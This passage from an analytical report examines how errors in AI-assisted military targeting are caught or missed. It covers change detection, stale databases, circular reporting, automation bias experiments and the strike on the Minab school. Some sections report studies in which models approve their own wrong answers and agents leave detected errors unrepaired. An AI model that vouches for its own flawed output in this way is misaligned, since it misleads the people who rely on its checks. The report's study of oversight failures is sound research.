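Change-detection software lines up two images of the same place, corrects for differences in angle and light, and marks what has changed. NGA already uses it. Its deputy director, Markham (2026), told Congress that automated change detection, feature extraction and pattern recognition together do about 30 percent of basic analytic work. That figure doesn't measure how many errors the tools catch.

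For a fixed target, the software could detect a new wall between a building and the military base next door, a new gate onto the street, or a sports pitch painted on a parade ground. It also flags shadows, snow and parked lorries, and raising the threshold to suppress those alerts will hide some real changes. It cannot detect a change of use that leaves no visible trace, as at the invented barracks.

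To check a target's label, software needs to compare the current image with one from about the time when someone assigned the label. If it compares this week's image with last week's, it will never flag a building that became a school ten years ago. The alert also has to reach the targeting staff. If imagery analysts learn of a new wall but the targeting staff work from a separate database, the old label will remain.

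### Open sources and no-strike lists

Software can check a target's coordinates against the no-strike list for protected sites nearby, and search public maps, news and websites for the building. For the invented barracks, such a search might within seconds find the 2021 newspaper report about the navy's departure.

Matching a target against the no-strike list can fail for simple reasons. If the list records a school as a single point at its front gate, 120 metres from the classrooms, software that searches within 50 metres of an aim point on the classrooms will miss it. A wider search would find the school but would produce more false alarms in a crowded city. Matching by name can also fail, because a Persian or Arabic name may have several English spellings. The list will omit any school that nobody reported.

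Public sources can also be wrong. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 1.96 million tweets from 48 professional open-source intelligence communities, in which about 9 percent of the content was misinformation. Fake imagery is a newer problem. *Google pauses AI satellite images, after fears of deepfakes in the sky* (Brumfiel, 2026) reports that Google paused a feature for AI-generated satellite images in July 2026 after journalists, human rights advocates and open-source analysts objected. One AI-generated image showed fires on and near Iran's Kharg Island. An adversary could also create a web page for a nonexistent clinic to protect a command post.

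If the search finds a school or clinic, the software should hold the target until a person has reviewed it. Finding nothing should never count as clearance. Under this rule, a fake clinic page would take up half an hour of an analyst's time and perhaps delay a strike, but a missing entry would not by itself make a real clinic look safe to bomb. The software should also save a copy of whatever it finds, because web pages change and disappear.

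### Language models in open-source intelligence

Palmieri and colleagues reviewed 74 studies of language models and AI agents in open-source intelligence, cyber threat intelligence and related investigations. More than 20 named hallucination, meaning fabricated or unsupported claims, as a concern. Only one measured its rate in the final output of an open-source intelligence system.

That system used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early 2025 model, to answer from a private collection of documents. Its citation accuracy was 96 percent and its hallucination rate was 4 percent. These results are far better than those of Onweller and colleagues, probably in part because a curated collection is easier to cite correctly than the open web. But if 4 percent of claims are unsupported and the errors are independent, a report with 25 claims has about a 64 percent chance of containing at least one unsupported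 claim. Other researchers cannot repeat the test because the data are private.

The review distinguishes a draft report from verified intelligence, in which every claim has a traceable source, confidence levels are calibrated, disagreements between sources are visible, and an analyst has looked for errors and planted material. None of the studies showed a system that met this standard in full. They also didn't measure whether people made better decisions with AI-assisted intelligence, which is the most important question for a commander. A high citation score doesn't show whether decisions improved.

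Knowledge tests are a poor substitute for checking individual outputs. GPT-4o scored 91 percent on a multiple-choice cybersecurity test on which human experts averaged 72 percent. But in another study, based on the real work of threat analysts, no model wrote acceptable reports on complex questions about who was behind an attack. Today's models are much stronger, so that result may be out of date.

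The danger from planted material has probably grown, since stronger models can write better fakes. In one small experiment, ten professional threat hunters were as likely to believe fake reports written by GPT-2, a model from 2019, as real ones.

The review team chose the 74 studies by expert judgement, so another team might have chosen differently. It also treated its own earlier system as the central paper, and much of the material concerns cyber threats rather than military targets. These weaknesses don't explain the lack of research on decisions, though a relevant study could exist outside the 74.

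### A model checking its own work

Asking a model to check its answer works fairly well against random errors. If a model randomly misreads a blurred grid reference 20 percent of the time, taking the majority answer from five readings reduces the error rate to about 6 percent. But if the model has learned to treat every long building beside a pier as naval barracks, all five readings will agree on the same wrong answer, and the agreement will look like confidence. Liu and colleagues argue that every repeated answer reproduces an error that the model consistently learned in training.

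*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured this with medical images, where, as in satellite imagery, the answer often depends on a small visual detail. Six models answered questions about the images and then judged their own answers in a fresh session. On average, they accepted 71 percent of their wrong answers. Each model was also more likely to accept its own errors than other models' errors, even though the researchers hid which model had written each answer.

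The team took problems the model had answered incorrectly and had it solve them again without seeing its first answer. It made the same error or a compatible one 79 percent of the time.

Asking a narrower question worked better. The model first names a visible detail that would distinguish its answer from a rival answer. A fresh session then checks for that detail without seeing either answer, and the result determines whether the original answer is accepted. For the barracks, the question might be whether there is a guard post at the gate, instead of whether the building is a barracks. This method's rate of accepting wrong answers was 14.6 percentage points lower than that of the best alternative the team tested.

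These were small models, and they accepted more errors on medical images than on general ones, so the 71 percent shouldn't be applied to military systems. Training can also improve self-checking. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) found that even small models judged their own solutions much more accurately after practising verification. This training is easiest where developers know the right answers, and they often won't know what a building in enemy territory is currently used for.

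Routine self-checks also guarantee little. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026), ten AI agents working through a command line checked their work more than 99 percent of the time, but many errors remained, and the agents repaired only about half of those they detected. The failed repairs would matter less in targeting, where a detected error could stop the process until a person took over.

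### A second model as reviewer

Several 2026 results suggest that a different model can catch some of the errors that self-checking misses. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) had a second model read the first model's answer and measured the probability it assigned to each word. In their example, the first model confidently but wrongly dates the US entry into the Second World War to 1942, and the second model assigns that year a low probability. The check takes little compute because the second model does not have to generate any text.

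They scored each warning signal by how often it ranked a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one, so guessing would score 50 percent. On a broad multiple-choice exam, the second model's surprise scored 73 percent and the first model's own uncertainty scored 59 percent. On some trivia questions, however, the first model's uncertainty was the better signal. These models were also small, but *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) reports a similar result. Among answers that a model gave very consistently, disagreement with other models was higher for the wrong ones.

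*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested AI review on 150 errors planted in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Two reviews by the model that had written the material found 42.7 percent of the errors, while one review by that model and one by a different model found 56.7 percent. Part of the gain may have come from the second model being a better reviewer, not just a different one, because two reviews by the strongest outside model did about as well as the mixed pair. A weaker outside model did no better than the original. The comparison is also harder to trust because the records for the original model lack its raw output.

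Adding more models brings quickly diminishing returns because they tend to make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences relate. The number of independent votes that such a panel is worth is

effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

where k is the number of models and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine models and a correlation of 0.39, the panel is worth about 2.2 votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be worth only 2.6.

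All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The panel's unanimous answers were right 91 percent of the time. Some of the errors may be reasonable disagreements, since the "right" answer was the majority view of 100 people. But *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) also found that, on 46 difficult science questions, GPT-4.1 and two of three Claude models gave the same wrong answers more often than chance would explain, and with high confidence.

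Agreement between models is therefore weak evidence that an output is true, but comparing models is still useful because a disagreement is a good reason to stop and look. Maven already offers models from several developers, so this check should be practical. But it mainly addresses errors that come from the models themselves. If two models read the same ten-year-old database entry listing a site as a naval barracks, both will probably report a barracks, even if different developers built them.

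Evidence from outside the models also needs enough weight to overrule them. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) replaced one of seven AI judges with a separate verification signal. The panel became more accurate, but only on items where the vote was close. Of its 569 errors, 370 were on other items, where one vote could not overturn the majority. In targeting, a recent photograph of children in the yard should be able to block a strike, however many models have agreed on the target's label.

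## When human review catches errors

A human's approval of a strike verifies the AI output behind it only if that person could have found out that the output was wrong and would then have stopped the strike. For example, a photograph of children in a yard can stop a strike only if someone looks at it and has the power to object. Governments often answer worries about military AI by saying that a human approves every strike, but approval alone does not show that the output was verified.

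### When approval is also verification

In the invented example of the naval barracks, the sailors left years ago. An officer who has to approve a strike on it needs access to the image and the dated sources, and enough time to look for evidence newer than the 2016 report. The officer also needs the relevant skills, since a lawyer may be unable to tell a dormitory from a warehouse in a satellite image, and an imagery analyst may not read the local language. An officer who finds a problem must have the authority to refuse without first proving that the building is civilian. The officer also has to judge independently of the machine, because someone who has just read "naval barracks" will tend to look for signs of a navy.

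A review can fail if any one of these five conditions is missing. If each held for 90 percent of targets, and the failures were unrelated, all five would hold for only 59 percent. The 20-second reviews that Israeli officers described in Gaza were too short, so the other conditions hardly mattered.

One person rarely meets all five. In a headquarters, the analyst has the image, the lawyer knows the rules and the commander has the authority. This division of labour works if the commander hears of the analyst's doubts before the strike. Otherwise, four signatures in a folder can all depend on one quick look at an image and so amount to a single check.

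### Automation bias and unwarranted distrust

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough independent checking. Katrina Manson describes an army artillery targeter who was sceptical of Maven at first but came to accept it. According to GZERO Media, the targeter ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept" as possible targets appeared, with little information about why the software had flagged them. The story doesn't show how many of those targets were wrong. Quick acceptance does little harm while the software is nearly always right, but someone who has stopped looking at the reasons is unlikely to notice when the software gets worse.

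Psychologists call it an error of commission when a user acts on a machine's bad advice, such as by bombing the old barracks. An error of omission occurs when the user does nothing because the machine raised no alarm, such as by overlooking a clinic that the software did not mark.

People can also trust a machine too little, rejecting its advice despite good evidence that it is reliable. Researchers call this algorithm aversion. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the USS Vincennes, the American cruiser that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988 and killed all 290 people on board. According to the paper, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. So an army can't make human review safer just by telling reviewers to distrust the software,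 because their trust has to match the software's accuracy.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

In late March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. In early April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. The Patriot system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes on radar, and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile.

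*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes the two accidents as a cascade of human and machine failures. The automated tracking and the Identification Friend or Foe system, which is meant to recognise friendly aircraft, both failed. The units' established practice also favoured the automated settings.

A human crew decided to fire on the Tornado, but under conditions that made it hard to decide well. According to the British inquiry, they had about a minute. The Tornado did not answer the electronic query that would have identified it as friendly, so the crew lacked the most useful piece of evidence. Their training had focused on recognising generic threats rather than spotting false alarms. A crew that believes a missile is coming towards it also has a strong reason to fire.

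Automation bias was therefore only part of the problem, and the low base rate of real threats was another. Coalition aircraft flew tens of thousands of sorties while Iraq's aircraft stayed on the ground, so almost everything in the sky was friendly. A crew that kept this in mind would have needed much stronger evidence before believing the classification.

The case applies only partly to AI targeting, because staff reviewing a building can usually ask for another day, while a crew that appears to be under attack can't. The comparison is closer when headquarters sets a pace that gives the staff only a minute to decide, as the crew had.

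### What the experiments found

Horowitz and Kahn ran the largest experiment on automation bias in a military setting. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's, based on the taper of the wings, the wing tips and the tail. Each participant saw ten aircraft, with either seven or ten seconds to identify each one. After most answers, participants received a recommendation said to come from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. Whether the recommendation was right or wrong was random.

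Participants with the least background in AI switched their answers after AI advice about 20 percent of the time. The rate was 25 percent among people with a moderate background and 16 percent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that people who know a little about AI trust it too much, while people who know a lot are more careful.

However, participants who switched their answers were not necessarily making a mistake. In the practice rounds, they correctly identified an average of 2.65 aircraft out of five, compared with the 2.5 expected from guessing. People who are close to guessing lose little accuracy by accepting someone else's answer. The experiment is therefore better evidence of who defers to a machine than of how much harm deferring does.

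*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) measured the harm more directly. In the first experiment, 135 people took part in a simulated drone mission. In each of 12 rounds, they saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, all marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which one it had carried. A humanlike robot agreed or disagreed with them at random. They then answered again and chose whether to fire a missile.

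When the robot disagreed, participants changed their identification 58 percent of the time and reversed the implied decision about firing 62 percent of the time. Their first answers were right in 72 percent of rounds, but their accuracy fell to 54 percent when the robot disagreed, little better than tossing a coin. When the robot agreed, they became more confident, even though it agreed and disagreed at random. A reviewer's confidence after seeing the AI's answer is therefore weak evidence that the answer is right.

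These participants had some reason to take the robot's advice. They were unsure of their own memory, they could no longer check the answer in the picture, and nobody had told them how often the robot was right. Asking for a second opinion and taking it is reasonable if the adviser is good. But an officer who has no current error rate for the software and can't open the evidence is in much the same position as the participants. Holbrook and colleagues stress that they designed the task to make the stakes feel grave, not to copy real targeting.

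Soldiers may do better than the public. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the aircraft test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the nine-country study. They looked at the easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice themselves. After adjustment for differences such as age, sex and AI background, the cadets followed wrong AI advice an estimated 8 percent of the time and the civilians 18 percent. The cadets also switched almost twice as often when they heard that the adviser had undergone extensive testing, which is sensible as long as the testing was good.

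The paper's headline figures for automation bias are lower, 3.9 and 9.0 percent, apparently because they are percentages of all easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right. The same way of counting undermines the paper's finding that both groups rejected correct advice about 45 percent of the time. The paper reports 516 rounds for the cadets, close to the roughly 524 easier rounds in which they would have received AI advice, right or wrong. A cadet who identified the aircraft correctly, received matching advice from the AI and kept the answer therefore seems to count as having rejected good advice, so the experiment shows little about distrust.

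It also doesn't prove that military training made the difference. The cadets were already much better at the task, scoring 77 percent during practice against 52 percent for the civilians. They took the test three years after the civilians, when chatbots had become common, and fewer than half of those invited completed it. Still, the result gives some support to a political declaration on military AI, endorsed by nearly 60 countries, that calls for training to reduce automation bias.

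Paul Lushenko studies what soldiers think of AI. He and the philosopher Robert Sparrow surveyed US cadets, and in 2025 he published an experiment on trust in AI within the US military. Kahn and colleagues summarise this work as showing that some military groups trust AI in theory but take a "conservative" view of how forces should use and oversee it. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), Lushenko regards Maven as a strong asset that needs clear guidelines on its use and on who is accountable for misuse. These cautious opinions are encouraging, but an officer who holds them can still accept the two-hundredth target of a shift without checking it properly.

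People also seem warier of a machine's moral advice than of its factual claims. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical decisions in a military setting, participants often doubted that a robot adviser understood morality, and none reported following it blindly. "I do not trust the morals of a computer," one wrote. This wariness may not help with targeting software, because a label such as "naval barracks" looks like a factual claim even though it largely determines whether an attack is permissible.

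*When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, pooled 106 experiments from outside the military. On average, a human working with AI did better than a human alone, but about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than the human or the AI alone, whichever was better. Combining the two tended to help when the human was better alone and to hurt when the AI was. Combinations also did worse at making decisions than at creating content.

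For Maven, this suggests that review was probably worthwhile when analysts identified 84 percent of objects and the software 60 percent. If the software has since overtaken the analysts, a reviewer who overrules it on a hunch could lower average accuracy. But average accuracy is not all that matters, because a reviewer who wrongly rejects ten trucks and correctly rejects one school makes the target list slightly less accurate but much safer.

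### What laboratory tasks leave out

Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) points out that tests of AI models show little about how people use them in hierarchical organisations under time pressure. Laboratory studies share much of this problem, because a participant who rejects the AI's advice does not annoy a superior or delay an operation. Real staff may also feel pressure to act rather than wait. Wood and colleagues list this tendency, called action bias, among the common objections to decision-support systems.

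The studies leave out some advantages that would help people do better in practice. Real analysts may know the area, have more than ten seconds and be able to call a colleague. The studies probably also miss some errors, which makes people look better than they would be. For example, the aircraft study could not measure errors of omission, because participants who received no advice had no chance to revise their answers.

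The most important difference between these experiments and field use may be how often the machine is wrong. The advice in the experiments was wrong about half the time, while a fielded system might be wrong once in 50 cases. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently very accurate system than with one whose accuracy varies.

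Suppose software is wrong about 100 of 1,000 targets, and alert reviewers catch 70 of the errors, leaving 30. An update then cuts the errors to 20. The reviewers now meet an error only once in 50 targets, grow less attentive and catch four, leaving 16. The strikes are safer, even though the review is much weaker. But if the enemy changes its behaviour and the software goes back to 100 errors, reviewers who catch only one in five would let 80 through, compared with 30 before the update.

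Just Security warns that de-skilling may also erode independent judgement, and people can pick up a machine's mistakes. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, participants who classified images with help from a biased AI kept making its errors after the help was removed, and extended them to ambiguous images. An analyst who has worked with the same model for a year may no longer be a fully independent check on it.

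Kahn and colleagues note that a command's procedures may instruct staff to trust software more than its accuracy warrants, which can produce the same outcome as automation bias. They also think early reports of seconds-long reviews of Lavender's suggestions were probably incorrect, and that Israel's conduct reflected the level of confidence its commanders had chosen to accept. They rely on later reporting by the Washington Post, while the 20-second figure comes from an officer describing his own work. Both accounts could be true, because a command that accepts a high error rate has little reason to give its reviewers more time. In that case, training individual officers to resist automation bias would change little.

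### The hearing of September 2026

According to Oliverio, witnesses told Congress on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions. They apparently spoke at a hearing of the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the House of Representatives. The commission's notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, lists witnesses from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston. It lists none from the Pentagon or its suppliers.

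Some of the organisations had already opposed the use of AI in targeting. In June, Human Rights Watch (2026) called for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions. The same month, more than 200 rights groups and advocates issued a joint statement demanding an end to AI in the chain of decisions leading to a strike. They argued that keeping a "human in the loop" cannot prevent the lethal consequences of faster targeting, according to CounterVortex's *Rights groups call to end AI in warfare*. The hearing's record includes a joint statement of the same date, which is probably this one.

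The Pentagon says commanders always decide. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, wrote in a March 2026 post quoted by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". He added that AI can cut processes from hours or even days to seconds. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, told Congress in May that Maven's tools "amplify human judgment". He also credited them with cutting the time needed to synchronise targeting in the Middle East from weeks to hours.

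David Deptula, a retired Air Force general who planned the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, told Task & Purpose that the critical distinction is between AI that supports the process and AI that controls it. In Global Security Review's *Why the “First AI War” is Still a Human Struggle* (2026), Matthew Fecteau, an Army lieutenant colonel who works with AI, argues that critics are wrong to say software has removed people from targeting, because analysts verify the intelligence, lawyers review it and commanders decide.

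Both sides can be right about the facts, because commanders may make every final decision and still, in many cases, not really check the AI output. Fecteau nearly concedes this when he warns that people may increasingly "validate model logic" instead of challenging it. He also writes that human operators reviewed satellite imagery and intelligence before the strike in Minab. If so, their review did not catch the error.

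The Pentagon could settle much of the dispute by publishing how many proposed targets its reviewers reject, how long they spend on each and how many errors they catch in tests. No such figures seem to be public.

The case for a moratorium is strongest if armies can't make human review work at the speed they want. But people also hit the wrong targets without AI, and a moratorium would remove tools that can find outdated records or detect a shepherd on a video feed. A narrower response is to set standards for the review. In a letter to Congress, a coalition that includes Americans for Responsible Innovation asked that a human operator approve each target "with enough time and information to exercise genuine judgment".

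A bipartisan House bill, the Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act, would make approval and verification separate requirements. Humans would have to oversee intentionally lethal uses of AI-enabled weapons, and commanders would have to verify AI-generated targets with a source other than AI, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026).

### Designing a better review

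No public study seems to have tested the usual remedies in real targeting work, so the case for them rests on related evidence and reasoning. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review that found the most effective designs make people engage critically with an AI's output and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust.

The most direct way to get an independent judgement is to have the reviewer look at the evidence and record an answer before seeing the AI's. This is not enough by itself, because participants in both the aircraft and the drone experiments gave their own answers first, and many then abandoned them. The procedure should therefore keep the first answer on record and send any disagreement to a third person, so that the reviewer can't hide the disagreement by switching answers.

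Suppose software nominates 1,000 targets, 100 of them wrong, and a reviewer who can't see the software's label is right 84 percent of the time, as human analysts were in the Maven tests. The reviewer would disagree with 84 of the wrong nominations and, by mistake, with 144 of the right ones. Another person would then have to settle 228 cases, which at half an hour each would take 114 hours, or a day's work for about 14 people. Sixteen wrong nominations would still get through. Reviewers would also know that the software had flagged everything they saw, unless staff mixed in some unflagged objects.

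Planting test errors would show whether reviewers are paying attention. Airport security already does this with software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of luggage. In targeting, a test team would slip false target folders into the queue, such as one for a school still labeled as a military site, and count how many the reviewers reject.

The results can also be used to estimate how many real errors reviewers miss. If reviewers refuse 40 of 50 seeded folders, they catch about 80 percent. If they correctly refuse 80 real targets in the same period, there were probably about 100 wrong ones, and about 20 got through. With only 50 seeded folders, the number that got through could plausibly be anywhere from 10 to 40. The estimate assumes that the seeded folders are as hard to spot as the real errors, so if the test team plants only absurd ones, reviewers will seem better than they are.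 The system must also make it impossible for a seeded folder to reach a unit that could strike it.

A minimum review time is easier to introduce. Ten minutes for each of 340 targets a day comes to about 57 hours, or seven people on eight-hour shifts. But an officer can wait ten minutes without looking at anything. A better rule would probably block approval until the reviewer has opened the latest image and the dated sources, and entered the newest evidence of what the building is used for. Commanders would need an exception for urgent threats, such as a launcher about to fire, and a record of how often they used it.

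A reviewer assigned to argue against a target looks for evidence that it is wrong, rather than confirming that the folder is complete. For the old barracks, this reviewer would look for signs that the navy has left. Spending half an hour on every target this way would again need a staff of about 20, so a command might reserve it for fixed targets near homes, schools or clinics. The objections can become so routine that everyone expects them and nobody acts on them. Israeli military intelligence created a devil's advocate unit after failing to foresee the 1973 war, but the attack of October 2023 still surprised Israel. The reviewer should therefore be able to put the target on hold until someone answers the objection in writing.

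Records of refusals would make it easier to judge how well reviewers catch errors. If an audit of a random sample finds that 5 percent of nominations were wrong, and reviewers refused only 1 percent of all nominations, they missed at least four-fifths of the errors. Commanders should not turn the refusal rate into a quota, because officers could meet it by rejecting easy cases. But they need to know who refused, why, and what happened next.

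The record of any refusal should also stay with the target folder. Suppose each reviewer has a 20 percent chance of approving a particular wrong target. If planners can resubmit it to a second and third reviewer who don't know about the earlier refusals, the chance that at least one of the three approves it rises to about 49 percent.

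## Independent sources and current data

Sending a target to a second reviewer helps only if that reviewer can catch mistakes the first one misses. Suppose two checks each miss 10 percent of errors. If their misses are unrelated, both miss the same error only 1 percent of the time (0.1 × 0.1). If they miss errors for the same reason, such as reading the same old database entry, both can miss up to 10 percent, in which case the second check adds nothing. A check is independent if its errors do not share a cause with the errors in the output it checks.

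Most real cases lie in between. If each check misses a share m of the errors, and φ is the correlation between their misses, then

share that both miss = m² + φ × m × (1 − m)

The last column of the table applies this to the 650 wrong targets that a 5 percent error rate would produce in 13,000 strikes. The middle row uses the correlation that Kohli measured among nine language models.

| Correlation between misses | Errors that both checks miss | Wrong targets left out of 650 |
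|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 6 or 7 |
| 0.39 | 4.5% | about 29 |
| 1 | 10% | 65 |

Adding more checks of the same kind soon stops helping. Suppose that 8 of every 100 wrong labels come from a database that every reviewer trusts. Those 8 will get through no matter how many reviewers there are. A search of local newspapers might miss 40 percent of wrong labels, while a reviewer misses only 10 percent. But if the search's misses are unrelated to the reviewer's, the two together let through only 4 wrong labels in 100.

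Shared errors are also hard to measure. A standard way to estimate the total number of errors is to multiply the number one reviewer found by the number a second reviewer found, then divide by the number both found. If each finds 90 errors, and 88 are the same, the estimate is 92. The reviewers found 92 between them, so they would conclude that they had missed none, even though the 8 errors from the database remained on the list.

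### Circular reporting

Circular reporting occurs when several reports seem to confirm each other but all come from one source. In the invented case of the naval barracks, a human source reports sailors' dormitories in 2016, and a clerk enters "naval barracks" in a database. An imagery analyst uses the entry to caption a satellite photograph. A language model then summarises the report, the entry and the caption, and a planner puts the summary in the target folder. The folder now seems to have four sources for the barracks, but the database entry, the photograph's caption and the AI summary all derive from the human source's report.

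Counting copies of one report as independent reports can greatly inflate confidence. Suppose the chance that the building is a barracks starts at 50 percent, and a report like the one from 2016 is three times as likely if the building is a barracks than if it is not. One report raises the odds to three to one, or 75 percent. Four independent reports would raise them to 81 to one, or about 99 percent, but four copies of the same report leave the probability at 75 percent. An officer who mistook the copies for independent reports could therefore approve a strike they would otherwise refuse.

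Language models make information easy to duplicate. If software stores its summaries where it later searches for evidence, it can cite its own earlier output as a source. A provenance record can reveal this, but analysts can't trace information past a paraphrase that lacks a date or a source.

### Stale data

Stale data were right when someone recorded them and have since become wrong. They are hard to spot because the original source was honest, the coordinates are correct and the entry has probably passed earlier reviews.

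The US military keeps a lot of old target data. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) maintains a database of thousands of possible targets, according to The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list*. Each target has a number and an agency responsible for keeping its entry up to date. The central database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry, according to a summary of a Los Angeles Times report in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule.

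In the mid-2010s, target data for Syria were sometimes 10 or 20 years old. If 2 percent of buildings change use each year, about a third of 20-year-old entries are wrong.

There may be too few people to keep entries current. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting withered as a career during two decades of counterterrorism. In 2017 he could barely find people to fill the jobs.

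### Deliberate deception

An adversary can also supply false evidence, such as decoy equipment, forged signals that suggest activity where there is none, and synthetic media (AI-made images, recordings or documents). Chance errors tend to differ from one source to another, but a competent deceiver makes the false evidence match across several sources. Agreement between a photograph and a radio signal is therefore weaker evidence when the same adversary could have arranged both.

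It helps to ask how hard each piece of evidence would have been to fake, and whether the adversary knew that anyone would look at it. A playground that appears in satellite images for eight years, starting long before a war, is more trustworthy than an online notice about a clinic, because the notice is easy to post, while the playground would have been hard to fake and an adversary probably had little reason to try so early.

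Deception can make a military site look civilian or an empty field look military, so general suspicion does not solve the problem. Staff who treat every sign of civilian life as a trick will end up bombing real schools.

### The school in Minab

Minab is a city in south-eastern Iran, about 16 miles from the Strait of Hormuz. AP reported in a reconstruction of the strike that the city's Shajareh Tayyebeh ("Good Tree") primary school was one of more than 30 schools with that name, set up for families close to Iran's Revolutionary Guard or other state institutions. Some pupils were children of officers at the Guard's naval base next door, and others came from local families. The school building had once been part of that base.

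Between 2013 and 2016, a fence went up between the building and the base, according to a visual investigation by The New York Times (2026). Satellite images show that watchtowers disappeared and three public entrances opened. A sports field appeared on the asphalt, and the walls turned blue and pink. The Washington Post dates the wall to 2015 and the separate entrances to between mid-2015 and early 2016. The school's exact opening date is unclear.

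In 2019 a US intelligence analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital tool. The tool had no link to the official target database, so the note never reached the commanders, according to The Decoder. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated the database. Each review probably made the entry look better supported, though a reviewer who only reread it added no evidence. In a letter to Defense Secretary Hegseth, Democratic Senator Tim Kaine (2026) asked why the school had stayed on the target list for years.

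The press accounts of the 2019 note need some caution for the same reason. AP and Bloomberg both relied on unnamed officials, who may be the same people, and Kaine's letter cites public reporting, so the three are not separate confirmations.

The building was still on the target list when the war began. People briefed on the inquiry told The New York Times that the DIA had passed it to Central Command coded as a military target, and that officers there used the agency's outdated data to create the strike coordinates. Accounts differ on how the building was labeled. The Decoder describes the label as a naval facility, while one of The Washington Post's sources said it was a factory. Another source mentioned an arms depot on the target list in the same area.

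The Decoder, citing The New York Times, reports that the imagery was seven years old. If so, it was taken in about 2019, when the sports field and the painted walls were already there. In that case, anyone who compared the picture with the label would have seen the mistake, even without a newer image.

Officers at Central Command are supposed to check older DIA data against imagery or other data from NGA, the imagery agency. Cohen writes in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence*, a July 2026 CNN report, that senior commanders also bypassed database warnings that intelligence on possible Iranian targets was severely out of date. Two sources said the commanders did this for "expediency" as they rushed to supply targets for the start of the war. Unlike a firm age limit, the warnings evidently allowed officers to keep using the outdated intelligence.

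### The strike on 28 February

Bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40 a.m. on Saturday, 28 February 2026, which was a school day in Iran. Teachers in Minab phoned parents to collect their children, and at 10:15 state media announced that schools across the country were closing. One father collected his ten-year-old son and offered a lift to two relatives, aged six and seven, who said their own father was coming. He went to a supermarket with his son and heard the explosions ten minutes later.

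Accounts differ on when the strike happened. The provincial governor put it at around 10:45, and UN investigators put it between 10:30 and 11:30. A father who was waiting outside told The Washington Post that he had arrived at about 11:20, just before the first blast.

UN investigators found that two munitions hit the school a short time apart, according to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026). The first hit the lower floor. Children then moved upstairs, and the second munition hit them there. The investigators counted seven detonation points across the school and the base. Amnesty International found that guided weapons had directly hit the school and 12 other structures in the compound, which makes a single stray missile an unlikely explanation.

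President Trump at first blamed Iran, and in July he suggested, without offering evidence, that satellite imagery of the site might be "AI generated". The case for US responsibility does not depend on any one image. An Iranian news agency released a video of a missile diving into the compound, and the open-source group Bellingcat identified where it was filmed. Eight munitions experts told The Washington Post that the missile appeared to be a Tomahawk, which no other country in the war uses. Iran had a motive to fake a video, but it could not have altered the US military's records, and a preliminary US inquiry also concluded that US forces were responsible. Together, these sources are stronger evidence than several copies of the video would be.

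### How many people died

| Count | Who gave it | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| At least 108 | Hospital doctors, that evening | A resident relayed the figure to AP; the doctors thought it too low |
| 156 | Minab's prosecutor | Includes 120 schoolchildren and 26 teachers |
| 157 to 168 | Airwars | 157 people identified by name, of whom 123 were children |
| 168 | Iranian state media | Total, as AP reports it |
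| At least 175 | Iranian officials | As US newspapers reported in March |
| 182 | Iranian state media | 168 children and 14 adults, as Cohen reports it |

The prosecutor's figure comes from *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026). The highest figure may have been relayed incorrectly, since AP gives 168 as the total and CNN gives it as the number of children. Airwars' count has the best support because the group spent months matching names and identities. The UN investigators' figure of at least 156 is almost the same.

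### The UN mission's findings

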